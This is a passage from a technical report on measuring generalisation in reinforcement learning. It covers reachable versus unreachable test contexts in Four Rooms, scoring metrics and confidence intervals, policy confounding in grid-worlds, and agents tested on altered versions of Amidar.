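The share rises from 1.4 per cent with 40 training contexts to 6.6 per cent with 200, 29 per cent with 1,000, 63 per cent with 2,916 and 97 per cent with 10,000. Excluding test contexts that are identical to training contexts barely changes these figures, because each pair has 140 possible starts (35 room cells without the goal, times four directions).

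The test can therefore change from one kind to the other as the training set grows, even if the researcher follows the same procedure. Researchers often plot the test score against the number of training contexts to show that more variety improves generalisation. On such a plot, a lookup-table agent that had practised every reachable state would score at least 63 per cent with 2,916 training contexts and 97 per cent with 10,000, so its curve would rise steeply even though it can't generalise at all. To find out whether an agent is generalising, the researcher has to plot the scores for reachable and unreachable contexts separately.

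If some pairs come up more often than others, even a small training set covers a larger share of the test than the formula gives.

At the small end, the hold-out is almost entirely unreachable, but it differs from the Delft unreachable sets. With 40 random training contexts, the expected make-up of a random test set is:

| Layout and goal of the test context | Share of test set |
|---|---|
| The pair occurred in training (reachable) | 1.4% |
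| Both occurred in training, but never together | 25% |
| Familiar layout, new goal | 13% |
| New layout, familiar goal | 41% |
| New layout, new goal | 20% |

Nearly two in five of the unreachable contexts have a layout from training, whereas every layout in the Delft unreachable sets is new. The 2023 sets used only familiar goals, while the 2026 sets could include both familiar and new ones. An agent that has learned its training layouts well but can't cope with new ones might therefore do much better on a random hold-out than on a Delft unreachable set, even though almost none of the contexts in either are reachable.

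In some environments, the share of reachable contexts doesn't depend on the size of the training set. If the layout and goal are always the same and only the start varies, as it could in the original Four Rooms, there is only one layout and goal pair, so a single training context makes every test context reachable, however many random starts the researcher holds back. In Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, two simulated running and walking tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, every context is also reachable from every other. Weltevrede and colleagues found no significant gap between training and test scores on these tasks and used others for their main results. In Reacher, the target can be anywhere in a continuous area, so a random test target practically never matches a training one, and nearly all random test contexts are unreachable.

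### Checks before scoring

A correct split can still give a misleading comparison if one part is harder for a reason unrelated to reachability, most likely the length of the route. Suppose the agent is next to the wall between the two upper rooms, facing a doorway in the top row, with the goal just beyond it. It can reach the goal in two actions. If the doorway moves down two cells, the agent has to turn, go down two cells, turn, go through, turn, and come back up, which takes nine actions. If each action has a 5 per cent chance of being an unrecoverable mistake, the agent's chance of success falls from 90 per cent to 63 per cent, even if it finds the new layout no more confusing than the old one.

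A careful evaluator therefore computes the shortest route for each test context and either makes sure the reachable and unreachable sets have a similar spread of lengths or compares scores only among contexts of similar length. The length of a route has to include turns. Tarazona Rodriguez turned each observation into a graph and found the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for this task. When every action counts as one step, a breadth-first search gives the same answer.

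Duplicate layouts are easy to overlook. If a researcher draws 40 layouts at random with replacement from 81, only about 32 of them will be different. Duplicates within the test set reduce the evidence it provides. If a layout appears in both training and test, a context may also end up in the wrong part. The evaluator should check for duplicates by comparing wall maps rather than seeds.

Goals need the same treatment, even when the walls never change. In a maze from ViZDoom, a set of tasks based on the video game Doom, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents with four possible goal positions and tested them with 14. They treat all the test contexts as unreachable because the agent can't move the goal. This is right only if the 14 positions exclude the four from training. If the four were included and all 14 were equally likely, the agent would already have practised finding the goal in 4/14,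 or 29 per cent, of test episodes. In Four Rooms, contexts with a familiar layout and a new goal belong in the unreachable part, but they are worth scoring separately from contexts with a new layout.

Finally, every test context must be valid and solvable. Editing a context can make it invalid. For example, if an agent starts in a doorway and the doorway moves, the agent is now inside a wall. This can't happen in the standard game, where the agent and the goal both start inside rooms, according to the Farama Foundation's Minigrid documentation. The agent can also always reach the goal, because one gap in each of the four inner walls joins the rooms in a ring. A generator that closes doorways or adds obstacles may block every route. If a tenth of the unreachable contexts had no route to the goal, even a perfect agent could score only 90 per cent on them, and the shortfall would look like a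 failure to generalise. The search for the shortest route also detects unsolvable contexts and shows whether the agent has enough time. In the 9 by 9 grid, according to Lipinskas, no task takes more than 20 actions, which is well within the limit.

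## How are agents scored on each part?

The most common score is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, computed separately for reachable and unreachable contexts. This score doesn't show why an agent fails. When a grid is small enough to list every state, researchers also measure how much of it the agent has explored, how often its moves are right and how accurate its predictions are.

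### Scores from test episodes

Call the reachable test contexts $C_r$ and the unreachable ones $C_u$. For either part $P$, the mean return of a policy is

$$\mathbf{R}_P(\pi) = \frac{1}{|C_P|} \sum_{c \in C_P} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, c\Big].$$

In the Delft version of Four Rooms, this undiscounted return is the success rate. It doesn't depend on the length of the route, so an agent that reaches the goal in thirty actions when ten would be enough still scores 1.

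In the 2023 paper, Weltevrede and colleagues score the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest predicted Q-value. This is a strict test in a deterministic game, because a greedy agent that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop until time runs out. An agent that moves at random can't get stuck in this way, and will nearly always reach the goal if the time limit is long enough. The success rate therefore depends on the time limit and the rule for choosing actions, as well as on what the agent has learned.

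The choice of rule can greatly affect scores for PPO, which learns a probability for each action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and tested them under both rules. On held-out levels of the game Miner, the agents scored 5.93 when they drew actions from their learned probabilities. When they always took the most probable action, they scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of an agent moving at random. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action did better. Keshari recommends stating the rule and reporting a random agent's score on both the training and the held-out levels. In Four Rooms, the reachable and unreachable parts each need their own random-agent score, because one part may have shorter routes.

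The gap between training and test also splits in two:

$$\text{GenGap}_r = \mathbf{R}_{train} - \mathbf{R}_r, \qquad \text{GenGap}_u = \mathbf{R}_{train} - \mathbf{R}_u.$$

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the training score and leaves $\mathbf{R}_r - \mathbf{R}_u$. An agent that is bad at everything can still have a small gap. In Heist, a game that gives a reward of 0 or 10 per level, Keshari's greedy agents had a gap of only 0.71 but did worse than random play on both the training and held-out levels.

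### How pooling can reverse a ranking

If a fraction $p$ of the test contexts is reachable, the pooled score is

$$\mathbf{R}_{pooled} = p\,\mathbf{R}_r + (1-p)\,\mathbf{R}_u.$$

Here are two agents with invented scores:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable contexts | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Unreachable contexts | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Pooled, 80% reachable | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Pooled, 20% reachable | 0.44 | 0.71 |

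Agent A wins the first pooled test by ten points and loses the second by 27, although neither agent has changed. The ranking flips when the share of reachable contexts is $p = 0.40/0.63$, or about 63 per cent, because A's lead of 0.23 on reachable contexts then balances its deficit of 0.40 on unreachable ones. A random hold-out in the 9 by 9 grid reaches that share at roughly 2,900 training contexts. Two researchers who generated different numbers of contexts could therefore disagree about which agent generalises better, even if each agent's score on each part stayed the same.

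### Scores over the whole reachable space

Test episodes start from only a few of the reachable states, but in a small grid a program can check every reachable state. It searches backwards from the goal to find $d(s)$, the smallest number of actions that leads from state $s$ to the goal. The best possible return from $s$ is $V^*(s) = \gamma^{d(s)-1}$, and an action is optimal if it brings the agent one action closer to the goal. The formulas below leave out states in which the episode has already ended.

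The first measure is the fraction of reachable states in which the greedy action is optimal:

$$\text{Optimal}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S_r|} \sum_{s \in S_r} \mathbb{1}\big[\,Q^*(s,\pi(s)) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)\,\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the equality holds and 0 otherwise. Sometimes two actions are equally good, such as turning left or right when the agent has to turn around, and the program should accept both.

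This fraction can differ widely from the success rate. An agent that always turns left three times instead of turning right can reach every goal, but it chooses a worse action in every state where a right turn is the only best move. Another agent might play perfectly except in one state, where it stands in a doorway facing the next room and turns left instead of going forward. It then correctly turns back, which returns it to the same state, and it repeats the mistake until time runs out. Its moves are optimal in 155 of the 156 states for that layout and goal, but it fails in every episode that takes it through that doorway in that direction.

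Weltevrede and colleagues use three more measures in *Training on Irrelevant States*. Two of them describe the training data. The fraction of state-action pairs explored by training step $t$ is

$$\text{Explored}_t = \frac{|\{(s,a) : s \in S_r,\ N_t(s,a) \ge 1\}|}{|S_r|\,|A|},$$

where $N_t(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ so far. This fraction can only rise, and a single try counts as much as a thousand. An agent that moved at random for long enough would score 1 without learning anything.

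The fraction of reachable states present in the replay buffer is

$$\text{Buffered}_t = \frac{|S_r \cap D_t|}{|S_r|},$$

where $D_t$ is the set of states in the buffer at step $t$. Unlike the explored fraction, it can fall. The 2026 DQN agents trained for 8 million steps with room for 500,000 transitions, so by the end the buffer held only the last sixteenth of their experience. The measure ignores how many copies of a state there are. A state with a single copy in a full buffer has about a one in 2,000 chance of appearing in any given training batch of 256. PPO has no replay buffer, so the measure doesn't apply to it.

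The last measure is the mean value error, which compares the agent's highest predicted Q-value in each state with the true optimum. If the size of each error counts and its direction doesn't, the formula is

$$\text{ValueError} = \frac{1}{|S_r|} \sum_{s \in S_r} \big|\max_a \hat{q}(s,a) - V^*(s)\big|,$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the network's prediction. The comparison makes sense only if the prediction leaves out any exploration bonus. The 2026 DQN agents learn one set of Q-values for the real reward and another for the bonus, but the PPO agents add the two rewards together.

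A small value error doesn't guarantee good play. In the 9 by 9 grid no task takes more than 20 actions, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ every optimal value lies between 0.83 and 1. A network that predicted 0.91 for every action in every state would have a value error of at most 0.09, but its predictions wouldn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Turning the wrong way typically wastes two actions and lowers the return by about 2 per cent, so an error of 0.02 in a single Q-value can change the agent's move. If every Q-value is too high by 0.1, however, the agent's moves stay the same.

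A researcher can also compute the optimal fraction and the value error over unreachable states. The 9 by 9 grid has fewer than half a million of them. The explored and buffered fractions are always zero for unreachable states.

### Total accumulated reward and value estimate error

Nobody can list all the states of a game like Amidar, and the best possible return from most of them is unknown. Witty and colleagues began with two conditions that an agent should meet in every state $s$ of the set under test, for every action $a$:

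$$|\hat{q}(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta, \qquad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta,$$

where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small thresholds. The first requires the agent to predict accurately how its own play will turn out. The second requires that play to be close to the best possible. For their experiments they turned the two conditions into two measures, value estimate error (VEE) and total accumulated reward (TAR):

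$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s), \qquad \text{TAR}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} R(s_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big].$$

TAR is the undiscounted reward that the agent collects from $s$ onwards, and VEE is positive when the agent overestimates its return. The value $v_\pi(s)$ in VEE must use the same discount as the prediction. Otherwise, an agent that correctly predicts a discounted return of 0.91 in Four Rooms would seem to underestimate its undiscounted return of 1.

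TAR alone can mislead because some states offer less reward than others. In Amidar, the player scores by walking along line segments for the first time. An agent that starts with several segments already filled in has fewer points to collect, so its TAR may be lower even if it plays perfectly. If no reward is available, every agent has a TAR of zero. TAR is still a fair way to compare two agents that start from the same state, since the best possible result is the same for both.

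VEE alone doesn't show how well an agent performs, since an agent that expects to earn nothing, and earns nothing, has a perfect VEE. VEE can also be positive or negative, so when a researcher averages it across states, overestimates in some can cancel underestimates in others.

VEE compares the agent's predicted return with the return from its own play, while the Delft value error compares the prediction with the best possible return. Suppose an agent is ten actions from the goal but will walk into a wall until time runs out. The best possible return is 0.91, and the agent's own return is 0. If the agent predicts 0.91, its Delft value error is 0 and its VEE is 0.91. If it predicts 0, the two errors are reversed.

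To find out whether a low TAR came from a harder game or a worse agent, Witty and colleagues trained a benchmark agent on each altered version of Amidar. The table gives each benchmark agent's TAR as a percentage of the baseline TAR:

| Change to the game | Benchmark agent's TAR |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
| One to four line segments already filled | 77% |
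| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

If the original agent earned 20 per cent of its usual reward with some segments filled in (an invented figure), the benchmark of 77 per cent would show that a much higher score was possible. A low benchmark is harder to interpret because it doesn't rule out a higher score. Removing enemies can't make the game harder, since any route that avoids all five enemies also avoids the ones that remain, so the benchmark of 14 per cent with enemies removed must reflect poor training of the benchmark agent.

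When they plot their results, Witty and colleagues also divide each VEE by the TAR in the same condition, so if TAR falls to a tenth of its earlier value, an error of the same size looks ten times larger.

### Seeds and confidence intervals

Since a single random seed may be lucky or unlucky, researchers train several agents with different seeds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for their mean score:

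$$\bar{X} \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\bar{X}$ is their mean score and $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores. The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three agents and 2.26 for ten. Each agent counts as one observation, however many test contexts it plays.

Advice differs on how many agents are enough. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the interval's half-width fell from about 90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, with little gain beyond five on most of its tasks. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) consider five too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few when a small share of agents fail badly. In their example, about 5 per cent of DQN agents fail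 this way, so ten agents have a 60 per cent chance of including no failures. When that happens, the resulting interval is narrow and too high. If Four Rooms agents failed at the same rate, the chance of including no failures would be 36 per cent with the 20 seeds of the 2026 Delft study and less than 1 per cent with the 100 seeds of the 2023 study.

Some researchers report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Patterson and colleagues object that this can hide real failures. With 20 agents, the interquartile mean would exclude the five lowest scores, even if those agents had failed in every unreachable context.

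The difference between the two parts needs its own interval, computed from each agent's difference in score, since every agent takes both tests. Detecting a small difference between two kinds of agent takes many runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared two kinds of agent on a 7 by 7 grid-world, training one of each kind on every seed. He estimated that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap would require 3 seeds if the gap was 20 percentage points, 11 if it was 10 points and 43 if it was 5 points.

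### What more seeds cannot fix

All 100 agents in the 2023 paper trained from the same 40 start states. The paper's interval therefore covers random variation in the initial weights and exploration, but not in the choice of start states. In the 2026 study's DeepMind Control experiments, each agent has its own training contexts. With five contexts per agent, for example, the first agent trains on contexts 0 to 4 and the second on contexts 5 to 9. Giving each agent its own start states in Four Rooms would require a separate $S_r$ and separate test sets for each agent, because a layout that is new to one agent may be familiar to another.

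The choice of test contexts adds uncertainty too. For a claim about new maps, Reveron-Fonseca writes the variance of a mean score as

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{seed}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{map}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{seed \times map}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{noise}}{n_s n_m n_r},$$

for $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ test maps and $n_r$ plays of each map. The four terms come from differences between agents, differences in difficulty between maps, maps that suit some agents better than others, and chance during play. A greedy agent in Four Rooms always does the same thing in the same context, so the last term is zero. The map term doesn't shrink with more seeds. Reveron-Fonseca estimated $\sigma^2_{map}$ at 0.091 for the simpler of his two agents. If Four Rooms contexts varied as much, this term alone would put a margin of about 9 points either side of a score from 40 test contexts,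 and about 4 points with 200.

The map term cancels when two algorithms are compared on the same contexts and the claim is only about those contexts. It generally doesn't cancel between the reachable and unreachable scores, because the two parts contain different contexts.

The bootstrap can also produce an interval. It redraws the data at random with repeats, thousands of times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting means. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) redraws the seeds first and then the test items within each seed, since results from the same trained agent are not independent. If all agents play the same contexts and the claim is about new layouts, the researcher should instead redraw the contexts once per round and use that draw for every agent. Otherwise the bootstrap treats a layout's difficulty as independent for each agent, and its effect averages out across agents.

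### Tuning on one part and reporting both

The Delft group tests its winning settings on new seeds, as Patterson and colleagues recommend. Patterson and colleagues add that the final interval still does not account for the possibility that the search picked the wrong settings. That is a real risk here because each of the 324 DQN combinations had only five agents.

A paper should also state which part the researchers used for tuning. Suppose one combination of settings truly scores 0.95 on reachable contexts and 0.60 on unreachable ones, and another scores 0.85 and 0.65. Tuning on reachable contexts selects the first, which gives a difference of 0.35 between the parts. Tuning on unreachable contexts selects the second, which gives 0.20. If two papers report results for the same algorithm tuned on different parts, a reader might wrongly conclude that one paper's method generalises better.

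## What does a good score on reachable states show?

An agent can get a perfect score on a reachable test without generalising at all. Witty and colleagues and Weltevrede and colleagues both come to this conclusion, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. An episode that starts in the reachable set $S_r$ stays there, so the agent meets only reachable states in a reachable test.
2. An agent that takes a best action in every reachable state therefore earns the best possible return on any reachable test.
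3. A lookup-table agent can learn a best action in every reachable state.

If all three hold, a lookup-table agent can get a perfect score, although it can't apply what it learns in one state to another. A perfect score is therefore not enough to show that an agent generalises.

The first premise is closure. The second follows from the Bellman equation. If a policy $\pi$ takes a best action in state $s_t$, then $V^*(s_t)$ equals the expected reward for that step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting the same equation for $s_{t+1}$, $s_{t+2}$ and so on gives, after $n$ steps,

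$$V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^*(s_n)\big].$$

As $n$ grows, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving only the policy's own return, so that return equals the best possible return. Each substitution assumes that $\pi$ takes a best action in that state, which is certain only inside $S_r$. If $S_r$ were not closed, the episode might leave it and the proof would fail.

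For the third premise, consider Q-learning, a standard method for filling in a table. After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards a better estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The entries converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every reachable state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. Because $s'$ is always reachable too, these entries never depend on the ones for unreachable states.

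### A lookup table on a reachable test

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind on a 5 by 5 grid without inner walls. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is at the other end of the same row. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. It receives 2 for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 on every other step, so the best possible return without discounting is 1.88 in training and 1.72 in the test. An agent that gets stuck until the 250-step limit receives −10.

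They compared two ways of exploring, both with Q-learning and a table. One was epsilon-greedy. The other, called UCB (upper confidence bound), chooses the action with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried actions. For each method they tried ten settings, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting, and reported the setting with the best test return.

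Both kinds of agent quickly learned the best route from the training corner. The UCB agents also reliably took a best route from the test corner. The epsilon-greedy agents did much worse there on average and varied widely from run to run, even at their best setting, in which 90 per cent of their training moves were random.

The training score couldn't show this difference. The best training route runs along a single row, so the agent needs the right move in only four of the 24 non-goal cells. An agent can have useless values in the other 20 and still get a perfect training score.

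Jiang and colleagues conclude that better exploration can improve generalisation to new environments. This is correct by their definition, under which one algorithm generalises better than another if it earns a higher test return after the same amount of training experience. But the agent is a lookup table, and all 25 cells were reachable from the training corner. The UCB agents did well because they had trained in the cells they needed. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore classify the experiment as a reachable test, and they doubt that "generalisation" is the best word when a policy succeeds only by fitting the reachable states.

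Visiting a state isn't always enough to learn what to do there. Jiang and colleagues also tried two table-based algorithms, policy gradient and Sarsa(λ), that learn from whole episodes. Both did worse than UCB but better than epsilon-greedy Q-learning, even though their exploration was about as simple. This is probably because one-step Q-learning passes information about a reward back only one state at a time, so a state far from the reward may need many visits before its values are accurate. An update from a whole episode can reach every state on a successful route at once.

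### What the training score leaves out

An agent can get a perfect training score by acting well only on its usual routes. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that in ordinary training, with a single task and no separate test, learning to act well elsewhere would be wasted effort and might use up capacity that the network needs. A reachable test samples reachable states off the usual routes. Neural networks can do badly on these states for a reason that doesn't apply to lookup tables.

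*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. As an agent settles into a routine, it sees the same sequences of states repeatedly. Within these sequences, otherwise unrelated facts always occur together, so the agent's own behaviour creates a spurious correlation. The network may then start to rely on one fact in place of the other.

The main example is a grid-world called the Frozen T-Maze. In the starting cell, the agent sees a signal that is either green or purple. It then has to cross the maze from left to right and finish at the goal of the same colour. The agent can always see its position, but it sees the signal only in that first cell, so it has to remember the colour. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one and −0.1 for every step.

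There are several shortest routes to each goal. Suppose the agent settles on an upper path when the signal is green and a lower path when it is purple, and the two paths don't overlap. After the first move, the agent no longer needs to remember the signal. If it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green, so it can choose the correct goal from its position alone.

An occasional mistake does little to stop the agent from relying on position. If the agent took the wrong path for its signal once in 100 episodes, relying on position would send it to the wrong goal in that episode. Each error turns a reward of 1 into a penalty of 1, so the average loss is only 0.02 per episode.

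A patch of ice added to the middle of the maze makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one, and vice versa. An agent that has seen a green signal now slides to the lower path. Being there has always meant the signal was purple, so the agent goes to the purple goal. An agent that remembered the signal would cross back.

Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in the maze without ice and tested them regularly both with and without it. At first, returns rose in both versions. Once the agents had committed to particular paths, the return on ice fell, while the return without ice stayed high.

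They also checked whether the agents were still using the signal. They swapped green for purple in the agent's record of recent observations, left everything else the same, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect in the upper right of the maze, close to where the agent chooses a goal. The effect there was weaker by 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, so the agents had learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and later stopped. The signal still had a strong influence in the starting cell.

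#### The formal definition

Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent's network uses, which may be less than the agent observes. Suau and colleagues say that the policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left-hand side is the reward in those states matching $\Phi(s)$ that the agent visits under its own policy. The operator "do", from the theory of causal inference, means that someone sets these features directly. The right-hand side therefore takes in every state that matches them, whether or not the agent ever goes there. An agent that arrives at the green goal under its usual policy always earns 1. If someone placed it there, it might earn 1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour.

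Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy lets the agent ignore a feature it would need in general, policy confounding is the cause. A lookup table does not have this problem, because it has a separate entry for every state and never learns to ignore a feature. Policy confounding is therefore almost the opposite of memorising, since the network has treated two states as alike when they need different actions.

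### Other grid-worlds and possible remedies

Suau and colleagues built two more grid-worlds with the same trap:

| Grid-world | What the agent needs to know | What is enough on its usual route | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the signal | Which path it is on | Ice moves it to the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has picked up the key | How far along the corridor it is | It starts close to the door, without the key |
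| Diversion | Its row and column | Its column | A sign forces it from the top row into the bottom row |

In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key from the beginning of a corridor and take it to a door at the end. In training it always starts near the key, so it already has the key by the time it nears the door. If it starts near the door in testing, it goes straight to the door without the key. The problem doesn't depend on memory, because it also occurs in Diversion, where the agent always sees its row and column. It learns to ignore the row because it never leaves the top one in training.

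PPO's test return rose and then fell in all three grid-worlds. DQN kept playing optimally in both versions long after it had found the best policy, probably because its replay buffer held 100,000 steps and still contained exploratory steps from earlier policies. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, DQN's test return also fell. Exploration ended after 20,000 steps in these runs, so the smaller buffer soon held little except the agent's usual routes.

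More randomness helped in two of the three grid-worlds. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer could handle the ice if it kept choosing a random action 10 per cent of the time, and PPO could if the environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones during training. The results in Diversion were similar, but in Key2Door the randomness didn't solve the problem. Suau and colleagues present these measures as partial remedies, and note that too much randomness can change which policy is best.

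#### The role of the advantage function

PPO's failure is a little surprising because one of the same researchers later argued that the advantage function, which PPO normally uses, should protect an agent against policy confounding (Suau, 2025, *Breaking Habits*).

The argument starts from what the network can't tell apart. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, given the features $\Phi(s)$ that its network uses. Let $\tilde{Q}$ be the average Q-value of all the other state-action pairs with the same features, weighted by how often they occur. The network's estimate of the state's value is the average over all these pairs, $V = P\,Q(s,a) + (1-P)\,\tilde{Q}$. Subtracting it from $Q(s,a)$ gives the advantage:

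$$A(s,a) = (1 - P)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big).$$

A pair that occurs almost every time has a $P$ close to 1, so its advantage is close to zero and it has little effect on the policy, while a rare pair keeps nearly its full weight.

Suau works this out for a new version of Key2Door, in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Suppose the network uses only the agent's location, and the agent is in the last cell before the door. These are the figures for moving right, into the door:

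| How often the agent takes the best action | Chance that it has the key in this cell | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. An algorithm that trains on raw Q-values therefore makes "right" more likely, with full weight, every time the agent arrives with the key. When the agent occasionally moves right without the key, the Q-value of 0 produces no correction. Training on advantages instead hardly changes the policy in the routine case and strongly corrects the rare mistake.

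Averaged over unlimited data, the two methods would give the same update. They differ in practice because each update uses a small batch, 32 samples in these experiments, and few batches include a sample in which the agent has reached the door without the key. The table also suggests why noise failed in the earlier Key2Door experiment, although the two versions differ in some details. If 20 per cent of the moves are random and half of those are correct, the agent still moves the right way 90 per cent of the time and almost never reaches the door without the key.

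Suau tested the idea with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that also learns only from its current policy. In all three grid-worlds, agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while agents trained on Q-values did badly in the test versions. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

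PPO may have failed earlier because of advantage normalisation, a routine software detail. Most versions of PPO subtract the mean of the advantages in each batch and divide by their standard deviation. If nearly all the advantages in a batch are tiny, this makes them large again. When Suau switched normalisation on, the agents again failed the Key2Door test. Two agents both called PPO can therefore get very different reachable scores. The evidence comes from three small grid-worlds built to show the problem, and Suau makes no claim about more complex environments.

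### Is "out-of-trajectory" the same as "reachable"?

Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such detours "out-of-trajectory generalisation". In *Training on Irrelevant States*, Weltevrede and colleagues describe policy confounding as complementary to their own ideas, but say it is unclear how out-of-trajectory generalisation corresponds to reachable and unreachable generalisation.

A state is out-of-trajectory if the trained agent does not usually visit it, and reachable if the environment allows the agent to get there. Suau and colleagues limit the term "out-of-trajectory" to other trajectories within the same environment, and stress that the detours in their tests are both possible and probable in the original version. Those detours pass through states that this report calls off-policy, which are reachable.

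The 2025 version of Key2Door is the clearest case. The rules are the same in training and testing. An agent that moves at random in training lacks the key in 16.8 per cent of its visits to the last cell, so the test starts in a reachable state.

The sufficiency proof does not apply to the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, because the ice and the sign change the transition function. The agent still meets only combinations of signal and position that it could have met in training, but a policy that is optimal on the ordinary floor might not be optimal on ice.

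The original Key2Door is harder to classify. The agent can't see whether it has the key, so Suau and colleagues define the state as the history of its locations. Every training history begins at the start of the corridor, so a history that begins near the door is strictly unreachable. If the state is instead defined as the agent's location and whether it has the key, the starting state in the same test is reachable.

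It also matters whether the agent can see the change. Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that usually fetches coffee by a direct corridor and visits the printer room only to make copies. When something blocks the corridor one day, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead of coffee. If the robot has a map that shows the blockage, this is like a closed doorway in Four Rooms, and the whole episode is in unreachable states. If the map doesn't show it, the robot is in familiar states with a changed rule. In Suau and colleagues' tests, the agent's observations don't show the ice or the sign.

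The problem also affects agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. *Deep SPI* (2025) explains that such a model can become unreliable when the agent departs from the behaviour that produced the training data. A plan that looks good in the model may then do badly in the real environment.

### Interpreting high and low scores

A high score on reachable states is good evidence that the agent can handle its training layouts and goals from places off its usual routes. For a robot that will only ever work in one building, this may be all its owner needs, and it doesn't matter whether the robot has memorised the building.

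The strength of the evidence depends on the number of test contexts. If an agent succeeds in all of 40 randomly chosen reachable contexts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 200 contexts, that upper limit falls to about 1.5 per cent. Even an agent that never fails may not be optimal throughout $S_r$, because the success rate doesn't penalise detours.

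An evaluator would need the training records to show generalisation with a test on reachable states. If the agent consistently acts well in reachable states that it never visited in training, it must have carried something over from other states, because a lookup table would have only its initial values there. Without the records, the agent could have earned the same score through thorough practice, without generalising.

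When an agent has a high training score and a low reachable score, it hasn't memorised the right action for every reachable state. It may never have visited the states it fails in, or it may have visited them too rarely to learn accurate values. Policy confounding is another possible cause, and it needs a different remedy. More exploration early in training won't help an agent that later discards what it learned, unless the algorithm keeps the old data.

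Testing the agent throughout training can help identify the cause. A reachable score that rises and then falls while the training score stays high, as with PPO in the Frozen T-Maze, suggests policy confounding. If the agent never explored the states in question, there is no reason to expect an early peak. A more direct check is to change the feature that the agent should be using, as Suau and colleagues did with the signal, and see whether its action changes.

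## How do trained agents cope with small changes they could never have met?

A lookup-table agent has nothing useful stored for an unreachable state, so it is expected to fail there. A neural network computes an answer for any state, and that answer might be good. Witty and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this in 2018. They trained an agent on Amidar, made small changes to the game that no player could have caused, and measured how much reward the agent still collected. In their opening example, they filled in one piece of track before play began, and the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its original level.

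Kansky and colleagues had already tested agents on altered Atari games in 2017, as Witty and colleagues acknowledge. Those agents used a causal model of objects and coped with similar changes. Nobody had yet shown that an agent trained directly on pixels could do the same.

### The game, the simulator and the agent

Amidar's board has 88 track segments, each running between two junctions. The player scores by filling in segments as it walks, and the episode ends when it touches one of five enemies.

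Witty and colleagues built Intervenidar, their own copy of the game, in which a researcher can choose which segments exist, which are already filled, where the player and enemies stand, and how the enemies move. By default, the enemies imitate the original game by following a timetable of where each one is at every moment. Nothing in the game is random. Every training episode began from the original game's default position, according to a poster by Witty, Lee and colleagues, *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

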